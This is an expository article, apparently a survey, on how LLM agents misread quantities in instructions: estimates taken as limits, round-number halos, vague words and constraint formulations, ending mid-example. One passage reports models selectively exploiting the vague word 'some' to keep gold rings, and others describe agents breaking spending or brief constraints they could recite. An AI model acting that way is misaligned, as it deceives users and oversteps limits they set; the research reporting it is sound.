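# How LLM agents misread quantities: soft estimates taken as hard rules, related errors, and the prompts and checks that guard against them

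## What a number in an instruction can mean, and the ways to misread it

People put numbers in their instructions to AI systems, such as how long a text should be, how much a job may cost, or how much effort they expect it to take. A system can read the digits correctly and still misunderstand what the person meant by them. This error is a quantity misreading, and its most typical form is treating a rough estimate as a strict rule. The consequences are largest for LLM agents, which are large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) working in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task, often with nobody watching the steps.

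Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to move a customer database to a new server and to write a report on the move, and adds four sentences:

> The migration should take about 20 tool calls. Spend no more than $500. The report should be around 800 words. The API accepts 100 requests a minute.

A tool call is a single action outside the model, such as running a command or opening a file. The API is the interface the agent's programs use to send requests to the company that hosts the new server.

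A competent colleague would take the 20 tool calls as the engineer's guess at the size of the job. If half the records were still on the old server after the twentieth call, she would carry on. If the count reached 60, she would mention it, because a job three times the expected size may mean that someone has misunderstood something. She would not spend more than $500 without permission. A report of 760 or 870 words would seem fine to her, and she would write more if the migration had turned up a fault that took 200 words to explain. The 100 requests a minute is a limit of the service, which will reject any request beyond it whatever the engineer would like, so she would pace her requests and feel no need to reach 100.

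An agent that treats all four numbers as limits stops at call 20 with the records split between two servers, or skips the final comparison of old and new data to stay within 20 calls. It also deletes the last warning from the report to get down to 800 words. It handles the spending and request-rate limits correctly. Nobody would notice the two misreadings on a small migration that needs 15 calls and a short report.

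When $500 isn't enough, the colleague has to go back to the engineer, either to ask a question or to propose a change. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing. The agent should act if one action is acceptable under every admissible reading of what the person wants, and ask if each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all. If the request is infeasible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. So if the cheapest migration costs $560, the colleague should propose raising the ceiling to $560 or leaving the archive tables behind for now. Asking the engineer what he prefers wouldn't help, because no answer makes $500 enough. By the same rule, an agent that can finish in 18 calls has no reason to ask what "about 20" meant.

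The effect of a number also depends on whether it is in the system prompt or the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It can request a tool call, but other software, called the harness, has to carry it out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together. Some companies call everything except the model the harness, while others keep the instructions separate. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about numbers. In that sense, the harness runs the tools, manages what the model sees and enforces limits, while the system prompt contains the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's request. The model has to interpret a spending limit written in the system prompt,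 but if the limit is in the harness, code declines any payment that exceeds it.

### Six features of a stated quantity

Researchers who build software to extract quantities from text have had to define what a number means beyond its digits. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) represents a quantity by four components: a value, a unit, a "change" and a concept. In its example sentence, one stock index, the DAX, fell 2% and another, the S&P, gained more than 2%. The value and unit are the same for both. The change component records that one index fell and the other rose, and the concept component records which index is which. Two of the researchers labelled 590 news sentences this way. They agreed perfectly on the values, a little less on units and changes, and on all the elements at once in only 62% of the annotations.

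Numbers in instructions need a slightly finer division, into value, unit, precision, direction, scope and status. Value and unit stay the same. A unit can be any noun that names what the number counts, such as "tool calls" or "dollars".

Precision is how far the true amount may lie from the stated one. Almasian and colleagues put "roughly" in the same slot as "more than" and "less than". This works for most news sentences but cannot record "no more than roughly $500", where the amount is both approximate and a ceiling. Round numbers are often approximate even without a word like "roughly". Linguists call the range of nearby values that listeners allow around a round number its pragmatic halo. *TabVer* (2024), a system for checking claims against tables, allows for halos as well as exact and "at least" readings.

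Direction is whether the amount is exact, a minimum or a maximum. English often leaves this to the rest of the sentence. Kennedy (2010), in *The Number of Meanings of English Number Words*, gives three cases with the same numeral: Kim has three children (exactly three), Kim needs to get three As (at least three), Kim may enroll in three courses (at most three). Linguists disagree about where the pattern comes from. An older view held that number words assert "at least" and that listeners infer the rest. Kennedy (2015), in *A “de-Fregean” semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals*, derives all three readings from a single meaning, on which "three" states that three is the largest number for which something holds. With □ for "in every permitted case" and ◇ for "in some permitted case", the two sentences about rules come out like this:

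- Kim is required to take three classes: max{n | □(Kim takes at least n classes)} = 3
- Kim is allowed to take three classes: max{n | ◇(Kim takes at least n classes)} = 3

Three is a minimum if Kim takes at least three classes in every permitted case, so she may take four but not two. It is a maximum if she takes no more than three in any permitted case. The sentence about the requirement can also mean that she must take exactly three. "You must run three tests" therefore permits a fourth test on one reading and forbids it on the other, and an agent has to use context to decide which is meant.

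Explicit wording removes most of this ambiguity. *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (2020), a study of software requirements, sorts English quantifiers into eleven categories. Nine have a definite meaning, including "exactly", "at least", "at most" and "all but". The other two, "some" and "many", are ambiguous, and the reader also has to supply the value.

A number's scope is what it counts and what it applies to. The engineer's 100 requests a minute might apply to the whole account or to each machine that connects. If the agent runs five machines, the second reading allows five times as many requests. Scientific measurements raise the same problem. According to *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a measurement has at least a value and a unit but may also name the thing measured, the property and various qualifiers. In biomarker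 research, the same figure can mean something very different depending on the body fluid, test, population or timing.

### Limits, preferences and estimates

Status is what the number is for: a limit, a preference, an estimate, a default, an example or a plain fact. The extraction scheme in *CQE* does not record it. "Spend less than $500" and "It will cost less than $500" would produce much the same entry, even though the first is an order and the second is a forecast.

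The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry explains this difference by separating the content of an utterance from its force. A speaker can say "You'll be more punctual in the future" as a prediction, a command or a threat, and the content is the same each time. The entry also retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the cart has to match the husband's list, while the detective's list has to match the cart. If the cart holds margarine, butter on the husband's list means he bought the wrong thing, while butter on the detective's list means the detective wrote down the wrong thing.

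The same test works on the engineer's numbers. If the migration takes 31 tool calls, the agent did something wrong if the 20 was a limit, but if the 20 was an estimate, the estimate was wrong and needs correcting. The same literature also distinguishes how strongly a speaker puts something forward, which separates a preference from a limit. Requesting and insisting both aim to get something done, but insisting is stronger.

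Computer scientists draw the line between limits and preferences in terms of constraints. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable result must meet. A soft constraint is a preference that a result may violate at a cost. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, illustrate them with a manager's staff schedule: no worker can take two shifts at once, and two consecutive days off would be nice. An estimate is a statement of what someone expects, and by itself it demands nothing. If x stands for one way of doing the migration, then the engineer's message amounts to this:

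- Hard: x is acceptable only if spending(x) ≤ 500.
- Soft: among acceptable ways, prefer a high value of quality(x) − w · |words(x) − 800|, where the weight w reflects how much the engineer minds about length.

The 20 tool calls appear in neither line. They are part of a forecast, which the agent should revise when the evidence goes against it. Hardening means mistakenly moving a preference or an estimate into the hard line, and softening means mistakenly moving a hard constraint out of it. The weight w is convenient in theory, but some planning tools have asked users to set numbers like it, and Lee and colleagues report that people found them hard to interpret.

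People also mix up these statuses. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell distinguishes an estimate, which predicts a project's duration or cost, from a target, which describes a desirable objective, and a commitment, which is a promise. He writes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a target or a commitment. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, from the same book, advises asking whether any single-figure "estimate" is really a target.

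An agent that treats an estimate as a hard rule may be misled by the wording. The engineer used "should" for both the tool calls and the report length, along with "about" and "around". The grammar doesn't show that the first "should" is a forecast (as in "the train should arrive at six") and the second a wish. A colleague can tell them apart by considering whether the engineer would mind if the number were off. He has to read the report, so he cares about its length, but the number of tool calls is a by-product that he will probably never look at. If every call cost him money, the same sentence about tool calls could well express a preference, or even a limit.

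A number can also be a default or an example. In "Retry three times unless the log suggests otherwise", three is a default, which holds until there is a reason to depart from it. In "Group the errors, for instance into five types", five is an example, so an agent that finds four types in the data should report four.

### The misreadings

Each feature can be misread in its own way, and status can be misread in several. The table's grouping, which is not an established standard, combines lines of research that have mostly developed separately, in linguistics, information extraction, the psychology of judgement and the study of agents.

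| Error | Instruction | What the agent does | Feature misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate amount read as exact | "around 800 words" | Pads a finished report of 770 words to reach 800 | Precision |
| Vague word turned into the wrong number | "Check a few of the migrated records" | Checks one | Value |
| Estimate or preference read as a limit (hardening) | "should take about 20 tool calls" | Stops at call 20 with the job half done | Status |
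| Limit read as a preference (softening) | "Spend no more than $500" | Spends $540 because the faster server seemed worth it | Status |
| Ceiling read as an amount to use up | "Spend no more than $500" | Finishes the job for $120, then buys extras with the rest | Direction, status |
| Irrelevant number taken as guidance | "The old server is in room 40. How many hours will the clean-up take?" | Gives an estimate that room 40 has pulled upwards | Status |
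| Wrong unit or bound | "Wait 30 seconds between retries"; "keep at least three backups" | Enters 30 in a field that counts milliseconds; deletes the fourth backup | Unit, direction |
| Wrong scope | "100 requests a minute", for the whole account | Lets each of five machines send 100 | Scope |

The number in the room example is an anchor, a number in the context that shifts a later numerical answer towards itself, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

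Existing lists of errors partly overlap with this one. The most detailed, which operations researchers built for *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), classifies what goes wrong when a model turns a verbal problem into a mathematical program. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) names eight common agent failures. One is "constraint prioritization failure", in which the agent recognises several constraints but misjudges their relative importance and breaks a core one to satisfy a secondary one. An agent that skips the comparison of old and new data to stay within 20 calls fits that description, except that the 20 calls were never a constraint.

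The errors can occur together, so separating them takes care. One agent might read "about 20" as exactly 20 but still treat it as an estimate. It would report that the job ran one call over the forecast, which does no harm. Another might understand that "about 20" covers 22, then stop at 22. Only the second agent has turned the estimate into a limit, and a more emphatic "roughly" in the instruction would allow one or two more calls at best.

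### Failures that look the same from outside

An agent can read a number in an instruction correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. It may understand that $500 is a ceiling, but add up fourteen invoices to $480 when the true total is $530, and so approve the last payment. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, surveys errors in comparing magnitudes, adding large integers and handling fractions in models that do very well at competition mathematics. Ni finds that training on varied numerical examples and support while the model is running help most consistently. For an agent with tools, a simple form of that support is writing a line of code to do the sum.

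An agent can also understand a limit, calculate correctly and break the limit anyway. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives an example from poker. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand relative to the pot, the rule it was following and its decision. In one hand it put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167, and it restated the rule correctly: fold if the chance is below the price, raise if it exceeds the price by more than 0.05, otherwise call. The chance exceeded the price by much more than 0.05, so the rule required a raise, but the model called. Misapplied rules like this were prominent among Haiku's errors but largely absent from those of a DeepSeek model, whose errors mostly came from bad estimates of its chances or from hands that were close anyway.

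Length limits are a more everyday case. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that models that reason before answering sometimes exceed a word limit because they focus on planning the content and neglect the simpler constraint.

The largest body of evidence on this split comes from *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), which gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints and then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. When asked to restate the brief, the models did so with 97.3% accuracy. But the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly and still failed to comply with one ranged from 7.9% to 93.4%, depending on the model. These rates should be discounted somewhat, because they depend heavily on which model does the judging, and under the main judge about nine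 in ten of the failures stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. Forgetting does not explain these failures, but some may still come from treating a limit as a preference, since a model could do that even while repeating "the budget is $500" word for word.

An agent may also have a motive to misread a quantity. In one scenario from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent is told to keep as many of its gold rings as it can, and a user then asks it for "some gold rings". The agent can take "some" to mean one, though the user almost certainly wanted more. The models in that study misunderstood selectively, when it suited their other instructions, but the outcome alone looks the same as an ordinary misreading of a vague word. Writing "three rings" would close this loophole but leave the two instructions in conflict.

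These distinctions determine which remedy might work. Better wording can help an agent that mistook an estimate for a limit, because it misread the sentence. It does little for a model that can recite the limit but exceeds it anyway. Kruthof found that having models restate the brief at checkpoints reduced such failures in some models but not in others. A check outside the model is more promising for these failures, especially because they are easy to miss. A plan that exceeds its budget triggers no error and looks complete, unlike a faulty change to a program, which fails a test.

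An easy way to distinguish a misreading from other errors is to ask the agent what the number allows it to do, instead of asking it to repeat the number. Asking "If the job is unfinished after 20 calls, may you make a twenty-first?" helps show whether the agent took 20 as an estimate or a limit, which asking "How many tool calls did I mention?" does not. The answer is only evidence, because a model can state a rule correctly and then act against it, as the poker hand shows.

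Checks outside the model are risky too, because whoever writes one must first decide what the number means. Code that declines any payment above $500 enforces what the engineer wanted. But if the engineer responds to a long-running job by making the harness stop the agent at call 20, this turns the engineer's own estimate into a hard limit, and the agent will leave the database half moved even if it understands the instruction correctly.

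## How models interpret approximate numbers and vague amounts

We can judge whether a model has misread "about 20 tool calls" only if we know how people read the phrase. Linguists have studied such phrases for decades, mostly with prices, clock times and numbers of guests, and some of their accounts are precise enough to test a model against. Most of the tests concern how precise a number is meant to be, and they provide much less evidence about whether it is meant as an estimate or a rule.

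### Round numbers and "around"

If Bob says his kettle cost $50, most listeners will accept that he may have paid $49 or $52, but if he says $48, they will take him to mean $48. The linguist Peter Lasersohn described this effect, the pragmatic halo, in 1999, and Manfred Krifka later explained it by the choices that speakers make. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express confidence, speakers round because it is simpler, because the listener doesn't need more precision, or because they don't know the exact figure and want to commit themselves to less. An unrounded number therefore sounds precise. Calling 52 "50" is usually fine, but calling 50 "52" can seem misleading.

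If an engineer asks for a report of 812 words instead of 800, the agent should suspect that something depends on the exact figure, such as a form with a fixed length.

"Around" and "about" mark a number as approximate without specifying how far off it could be. On Krifka's view, "around n" stands for a fixed interval whose width depends on the scale in use, so if people are counting in tens, "around 20" means 15 to 25. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, object that if 26 people turned up, "between 15 and 25" would be false, but "around 20" wouldn't necessarily be. They also note that "around 30" suggests that 30 is likelier than 22, while "between 20 and 40" doesn't indicate which number in the range is likeliest.

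Their own account treats the width as unknown. "x is around n" means that x lies within some tolerance y of n, and the speaker never says what y is. The listener has to weigh every tolerance that the speaker might have in mind. A value close to n falls within nearly all of them, while a distant value falls only within the widest, so hearing "around n" favours the close value:

P(x = k | "around n") ∝ P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|)

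The first factor on the right is how likely the value k was before the speaker said anything. The second is the probability that the tolerance is wide enough to reach from n to k. The sign ∝ means one still has to scale the results to add up to 100%.

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, work through an example about attendance at an event. Attendance is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener initially thinks all nine values are equally likely. She then hears "around 40" and considers tolerances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 equally likely. All five tolerances include 40, four include 30 and 50, three include 20 and 60, two include 10 and 70, and only the widest includes 0 and 80. The weights for 0 through 80 are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 25, so exactly 40 has a probability of 5/25, or 20%.

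When every value and every tolerance is equally likely, the general rule reduces to a short formula:

P(x = k | "around n") = (n − |n − k| + 1) / (n + 1)²

Here n and k are numbers of steps on the scale. In the example, n is 4 because 40 is four steps of ten, and the formula gives 5/25 again. Setting n to 40 would mean counting attendance in single people instead of tens, and the probability of exactly 40 would be only 2.4%.

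| Attendance | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own belief | 0% | 1% | 1% | 16% | 64% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Listener after "around 40" | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Listener after "between 10 and 70" | 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

The speaker in this example can rule out 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is by far the most likely value. "Between 10 and 70" is the narrowest interval she can state without excluding a value she considers possible. Égré and Spector compare the two phrases by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the speaker's probability divided by the listener's, weighted by the speaker's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two people assign the same probabilities. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40",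 so the vague phrase brings the listener closer to what the speaker believes.

That result depends on strict assumptions. The measure treats excluding a possible value as infinitely bad, so the speaker may not say "between 30 and 50" even though she is 96% sure of it. Égré and Spector also leave out sentences that state a probability outright, because they consider such sentences cumbersome. Still, the example gives a good reason why people write "about" in instructions. It is a short way to give a best guess and show that they aren't sure of it.

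The same calculation works for the engineer's tool calls. If the agent starts by treating every total from 0 to 40 as equally likely, and every tolerance from 0 to 20, then "about 20" leaves a 48% chance that the job needs more than 20 calls and a 12% chance that it needs more than 30. An agent that always stopped at call 20 would leave the job unfinished almost half the time. Égré and colleagues note that when people give the widest range that "around n" allows, it tends to be much narrower than 0 to 2n, so the 12% is probably too high. Narrower tolerances change the 48% much less, since the range stays centred on 20. If similar migrations usually overrun, the first factor in the rule raises the 48%.

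### The speaker's reasons

The listener in the attendance example accepts the sentence as true and updates her beliefs, but she doesn't ask why the speaker chose those words over others. The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, adds that question. It has three parts, where m is a possible meaning and u an utterance:

- The literal listener keeps the meanings of which the utterance is true and drops the rest: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise.
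- The speaker knows the meaning and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, less a cost C for effort: S(u | m) ∝ exp(log L₀(m | u) − C(u)).
- The pragmatic listener works backwards, from the utterance to the meanings that would have led such a speaker to choose it: L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m).

These parts alone don't produce a halo, because a literal listener who hears "$50" takes the price to be exactly $50. In 2014, Kao and colleagues added the speaker's goal to the model. The speaker may want to convey the exact price, the rough price, or the feeling that the item was too expensive.

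An invented example shows how a halo can arise just because a round number is slightly easier to say. A kettle cost either $50 or $51, with equal probability, and Bob is equally likely to care about the exact price or only the rough one. When he cares about the exact price, he states it. When he doesn't, he says "fifty" twice as often as "fifty-one" because it takes less effort. If the kettle cost $50, Bob therefore says "$50" with probability 5/6, since he always says it in the exact case and says it two times in three in the rough case. If it cost $51, he says "$50" with probability 1/3. A listener who hears "$50" should therefore be 71% sure that the price was exactly $50. Bob says "$51" with probability 2/3 if the kettle cost $51 and 1/6 if it cost $50, so a listener who hears "$51" should be 80% sure that the price was exactly $51.

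The same reasoning covers exaggeration. If Bob says the kettle cost $10,000, the listener knows that kettles don't cost that much and concludes that he wanted to complain. Égré and colleagues apply the model to speakers who are unsure of the amount themselves. In their version, each further round of the speaker and listener reasoning about each other makes an "around" statement stronger evidence for the central values.

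### Models and the price of a kettle

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, used this theory to test three models of the time: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read short scenes about an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop. In one scene, Daniel has bought a kettle, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Daniel answers, "It cost $47." The model then had to give the probability that the kettle cost $50. They varied the stated price and the candidate price, using round amounts such as $50, $500 and $1,000 and non-round ones a dollar or more above them. They averaged ten answers to each question and compared the results with the human judgements that Kao and colleagues had collected.

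The models leaned towards literal readings. Their correlations with human judgements were 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.528 for Claude and 0.365 for Gemini. As the stated price rose, only Claude consistently became more likely to interpret it as exaggeration. To measure the halo effect, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probability of the exact stated price with the probability of other prices within $3 of it. People slightly preferred exact readings for sharp numbers. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, favouring exact readings for round numbers, which people interpret most loosely.

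The models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed to interpret Daniel's answer but failed to apply it. When the researchers asked how likely each price was, without giving a statement to interpret, the models' answers correlated with people's at between 0.889 and 0.93. The researchers then put each model's own estimates of prices, and of when buyers find a price too high, into the RSA equations. The results correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9, but only at up to 0.635 with the answers the same model had given when asked directly. The 0.9 is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned two parameters of the equations to human data.

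Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tried adding a worked example of the reasoning to the prompt. In it, Anne says her new toaster cost $1,000. The reasoning covers what she might want to convey and the fact that toasters don't normally cost $1,000, and it ends with the conclusion that she is exaggerating because she is upset. They also tested shorter examples with only the point about normal prices or only the point about Anne's goals. The table gives each version's correlation with human judgements. For the last column, the researchers computed the RSA equations using the model's estimates, including its estimates of what a speaker would say.

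| Model | No example | Full example | Normal prices only | Speaker's goals only | Equations computed outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.579 | 0.70 | 0.472 | 0.783 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.596 | 0.552 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.365 | 0.603 | 0.774 | 0.501 | 0.76 |

The full example helped all three models, though Claude only slightly. The shorter example about normal prices helped each of them more, which casts some doubt on the idea that a model needs to follow the whole theory. One reason may be that the question in the full example, as printed, is whether Anne finds the toaster expensive, while the question in the shorter ones is what it cost, which is closer to the real task. The correlations also combine exaggerated prices with rounded ones, and the example is about exaggeration, so they don't show how much any of the prompts improved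 the models' interpretation of round numbers.

Newer models still take prices more literally than people do, at least in some cases. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 psychology experiments, including the price task, into a common format and ran them on 50 models released up to April 2026. In one item, Fred has bought a laptop and says, "It cost $51." People spread their probability over $50, $51, $500, $501, $1,000 and $1,001, and put about 19% on the literal $51. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% there on average. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90–95% on $51 in five runs, but in the other five it favored no interpretation, giving every price the same value.

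Wu and colleagues chose this item because the mismatch was severe, and they call such items illustrative rather than representative. Across the whole price experiment, the squared correlation with the original human answers was 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.79 for a new group of 30 people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is equivalent to a plain correlation of about 0.62, well above the older Gemini's 0.365 without help, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the scoring differs.

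The laptop item is also a poor test of halos. $51 is a sharp number, and people doubted it because they know laptops don't cost $51. The 2025 models had that kind of knowledge but didn't use it. Part of the human spread may also come from disagreement, since an average of 19% could combine some people who were sure of $51 with others who dismissed it. Repeated runs of one model, by contrast, tend to give nearly the same answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, answers from Claude Opus varied only 10% as much as people's did, and answers from Gemini 38% as much.

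### What "about" tells a model

Adding "about" to a number affects how models judge the speaker. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared models with the results of an experiment in which 371 people read short dialogues and rated one of the speakers. In one dialogue, Jamie says that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent processing a theft claim or to a friend casually thinking of buying one. People rated speakers as more competent when they gave the plain number, and the difference was larger where precision mattered, as in the insurance claim. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction right for all ten effects that the human experiment had established.

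The models were less accurate about the size of the effects. Mühlenbernd divided each model effect by the human one and averaged how far the ratios were from 1, so a perfect match would score 0. With plain instructions, GPT scored 0.39, Claude 0.54 and Gemini 1.48. Gemini often exaggerated the effects by a factor of two or three. When he asked the models to list two or three plausible reasons for the speaker's wording before they answered, the error fell to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini but barely changed for GPT. A worked example about whether an approximate answer suited the situation raised the error to 0.72 for Claude and 2.09 for Gemini.

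The two studies suggest that the useful kind of reasoning depends on what the model has overlooked, so considering why the user gave a number may not always be the best approach. In the kettle experiment, the example about the speaker's goals helped least and the one about normal prices helped most. The studies don't contradict each other, because models were asked for an impression of the speaker in one and an amount in the other.

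### From prices to instructions

Price judgements can show whether a model allows for approximation and whether it uses what it knows about the world when it reads a number. The second is probably more important for agents. The 2025 models knew what kettles cost but didn't use that knowledge when interpreting prices. An agent might similarly know that database migrations tend to overrun and still take "about 20 tool calls" at face value, though this is an inference from shopping to software.

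These tests cannot show whether a model will treat a number as a limit, because the statement about Daniel's $47 reports a past event and gives no instruction. A model whose halos match people's exactly could still mistake an estimate for a limit. Detecting that mistake requires tests that include instructions, such as tests of whether models treat "must" as stronger than "should".

The experiments also differ from the conditions agents work in. The models saw a single exchange and had to state a probability, whereas an agent sees the surrounding files and messages and acts on a reading without stating a probability. A model that is 100% sure of the laptop's $51 price in a questionnaire might still question that price on an invoice listing ten other laptops at $1,000.

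The human reading is also not always the best one for an agent. If Fred files an expense claim for $51, his employer wants the agent to pay $51, and an agent that seriously considered $501 would be a nuisance. Literal reading does harm mainly when the writer was estimating or rounding and the agent works to be more exact than anyone wanted. *StreetMath*, a benchmark of everyday approximation, found that five small models generally tried to compute exact values or call tools even when a task called for a rough answer. An agent that did the same might count every remaining record when the engineer only asked roughly how many were left.

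### Vague words that become amounts

Instructions also contain amounts without numbers, such as "a few records", "slightly more memory" or "unlikely to need a restart", and the model has to supply the values.

Words for probability are the best studied of these vague expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models rate eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with a summary of 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on the fixed points, with "even chance" at 50. Most of the models' other ratings were somewhat higher than the human ones. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Few people would answer near 37, though, because some take "possible" to mean barely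 above zero and others close to 50.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fits, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, the average error of a model that always answers 50. The strongest models in the test were consistent, so an agent built on one of them should roughly understand "unlikely to need more than 20 calls". But context can shift the interpretation. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models, and to a much lesser extent people, assigned a higher probability to the same word when they believed the statement it was attached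 to.

There is less evidence on how models interpret words like "a few". *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of models that process images, cites an earlier comparison that asked language models questions such as whether "many" of 500 balls are yellow. The models' answers matched people's better for crisp quantifiers than for vague ones. *VAQUUM* also notes that "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. Similarly, an engineer who writes "a few records need checking" is asking for a check, while "few records need checking" sounds more like permission to skip most of it.

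*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) is the study closest to an agent's work, because the model had to act on a vague word such as "slightly". Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how a team divided its time between three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100%. It received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the new shares through a tool call. Across 6,620 runs, Tabach changed only the starting share or the word for the size of the increase, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically".

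When no starting share was mentioned, the ten words produced only five different median results. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led the model to allocate 50% of the time to innovation, in every run at the setting with the least randomness. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as advice to be moderate. The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. The rank correlation between a word's assumed strength and the result was 0.845, so the results broadly followed the order of strength but didn't reflect finer distinctions. The model might also have chosen 50% for a plain "more time", which Tabach didn't test, so that figure may have little to do with the weak words themselves.

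When the instruction gave the current share, the word often mattered less than the starting point. From a start of 0% or 5%, strong words produced results about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. From 50%, the gap was 5 points. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Some of this is sensible, since a colleague would also make smaller changes when there was less room. But a user who wrote "drastically" at 75% and got the same five-point increase as for "slightly" would probably feel that the model had ignored the word.

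The model behaved more strangely near the limit, when Innovation started at 89% and only 11 points were left to give. The five weaker words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no change in any of their 30 runs each, and "dramatically" led to none in 29 of 30. In these runs the model acknowledged the request but didn't call the tool, usually pointing out that the shares must add up to 100%. "Drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%. Tabach suggests that the model took "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", which it could still do, and took the other four to require an increase of a certain size, which it couldn't make. If he is right, the model treated a vague word as a minimum and made no increase at all when it couldn't meet that minimum.

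Raising the randomness setting spread the results out but did not restore the lost distinctions. Tabach tested only one small model, the same one that missed by 15 points in the test with probability words, so other models may behave differently. Tabach also had no human results to compare with. People might also blur "somewhat" and "mildly", although they do keep some words of degree apart. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several human studies and puts "very likely" at 85%, "quite likely" at 72%, "rather likely" at 69% and "somewhat likely" at 59%. Tabach's experiment does rule out the tool and the arithmetic as causes, because the model set exactly the right share when the instruction gave an exact number.

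## Preferences and estimates turned into hard constraints

When a language model translates a request into a mathematical program, it has to decide whether each number is a rule. The program consists of the choices open to a planner, the conditions that every plan must meet, and a quantity to minimise or maximise. Software called a solver then finds the best plan. Each number in the request ends up in a condition, in the quantity to minimise or maximise, or nowhere, so anyone who reads the program can see how the model interpreted that number. Companies plan deliveries, production and staffing with such programs, and researchers have tried many ways of getting language models to write them.

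### Hard and soft constraints as formulas

*ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) has notation for both kinds of constraint. Let x be a complete plan and f₀(x) the quantity the planner wants to keep low, such as money spent or hours worked.

- A hard constraint has the form h(x) ≤ 0, so the engineer's $500 ceiling becomes spending(x) − 500 ≤ 0.
- A preference has a violation function v(x), which is 0 if the plan satisfies the preference and positive if it doesn't, like the |words(x) − 800| for the engineer's report.
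- With a weighted penalty, the solver minimises f₀(x) + w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …, where each weight w is the price of one unit of violation.
- With a lexicographic order, the solver minimises V₁(x), then V₂(x) and so on, and f₀(x) last. V₁ adds up the violations of the most important preferences, V₂ those of the next most important. Each step chooses only among the plans that tied in the steps before.

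A weighted penalty lets a large enough saving buy out a preference, and a lexicographic order never does.

Suppose a factory manager has 100 orders to divide between two production lines. Line A can take up to 80 orders at a cost of 1 each, and line B can take up to 40 at a cost of 3 each. She wants to keep costs low and the lines "balanced as far as possible". If a is the number of orders for line A and b the number for line B, the hard constraints are a + b = 100, a ≤ 80 and b ≤ 40. The cost is a + 3b, and the imbalance is |a − b|.

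A model that treats the preference as a hard constraint writes a = b. Line B would then have to take 50 orders, ten more than it can, so the solver finds no solution. The manager gets no plan, although her request was easy to satisfy.

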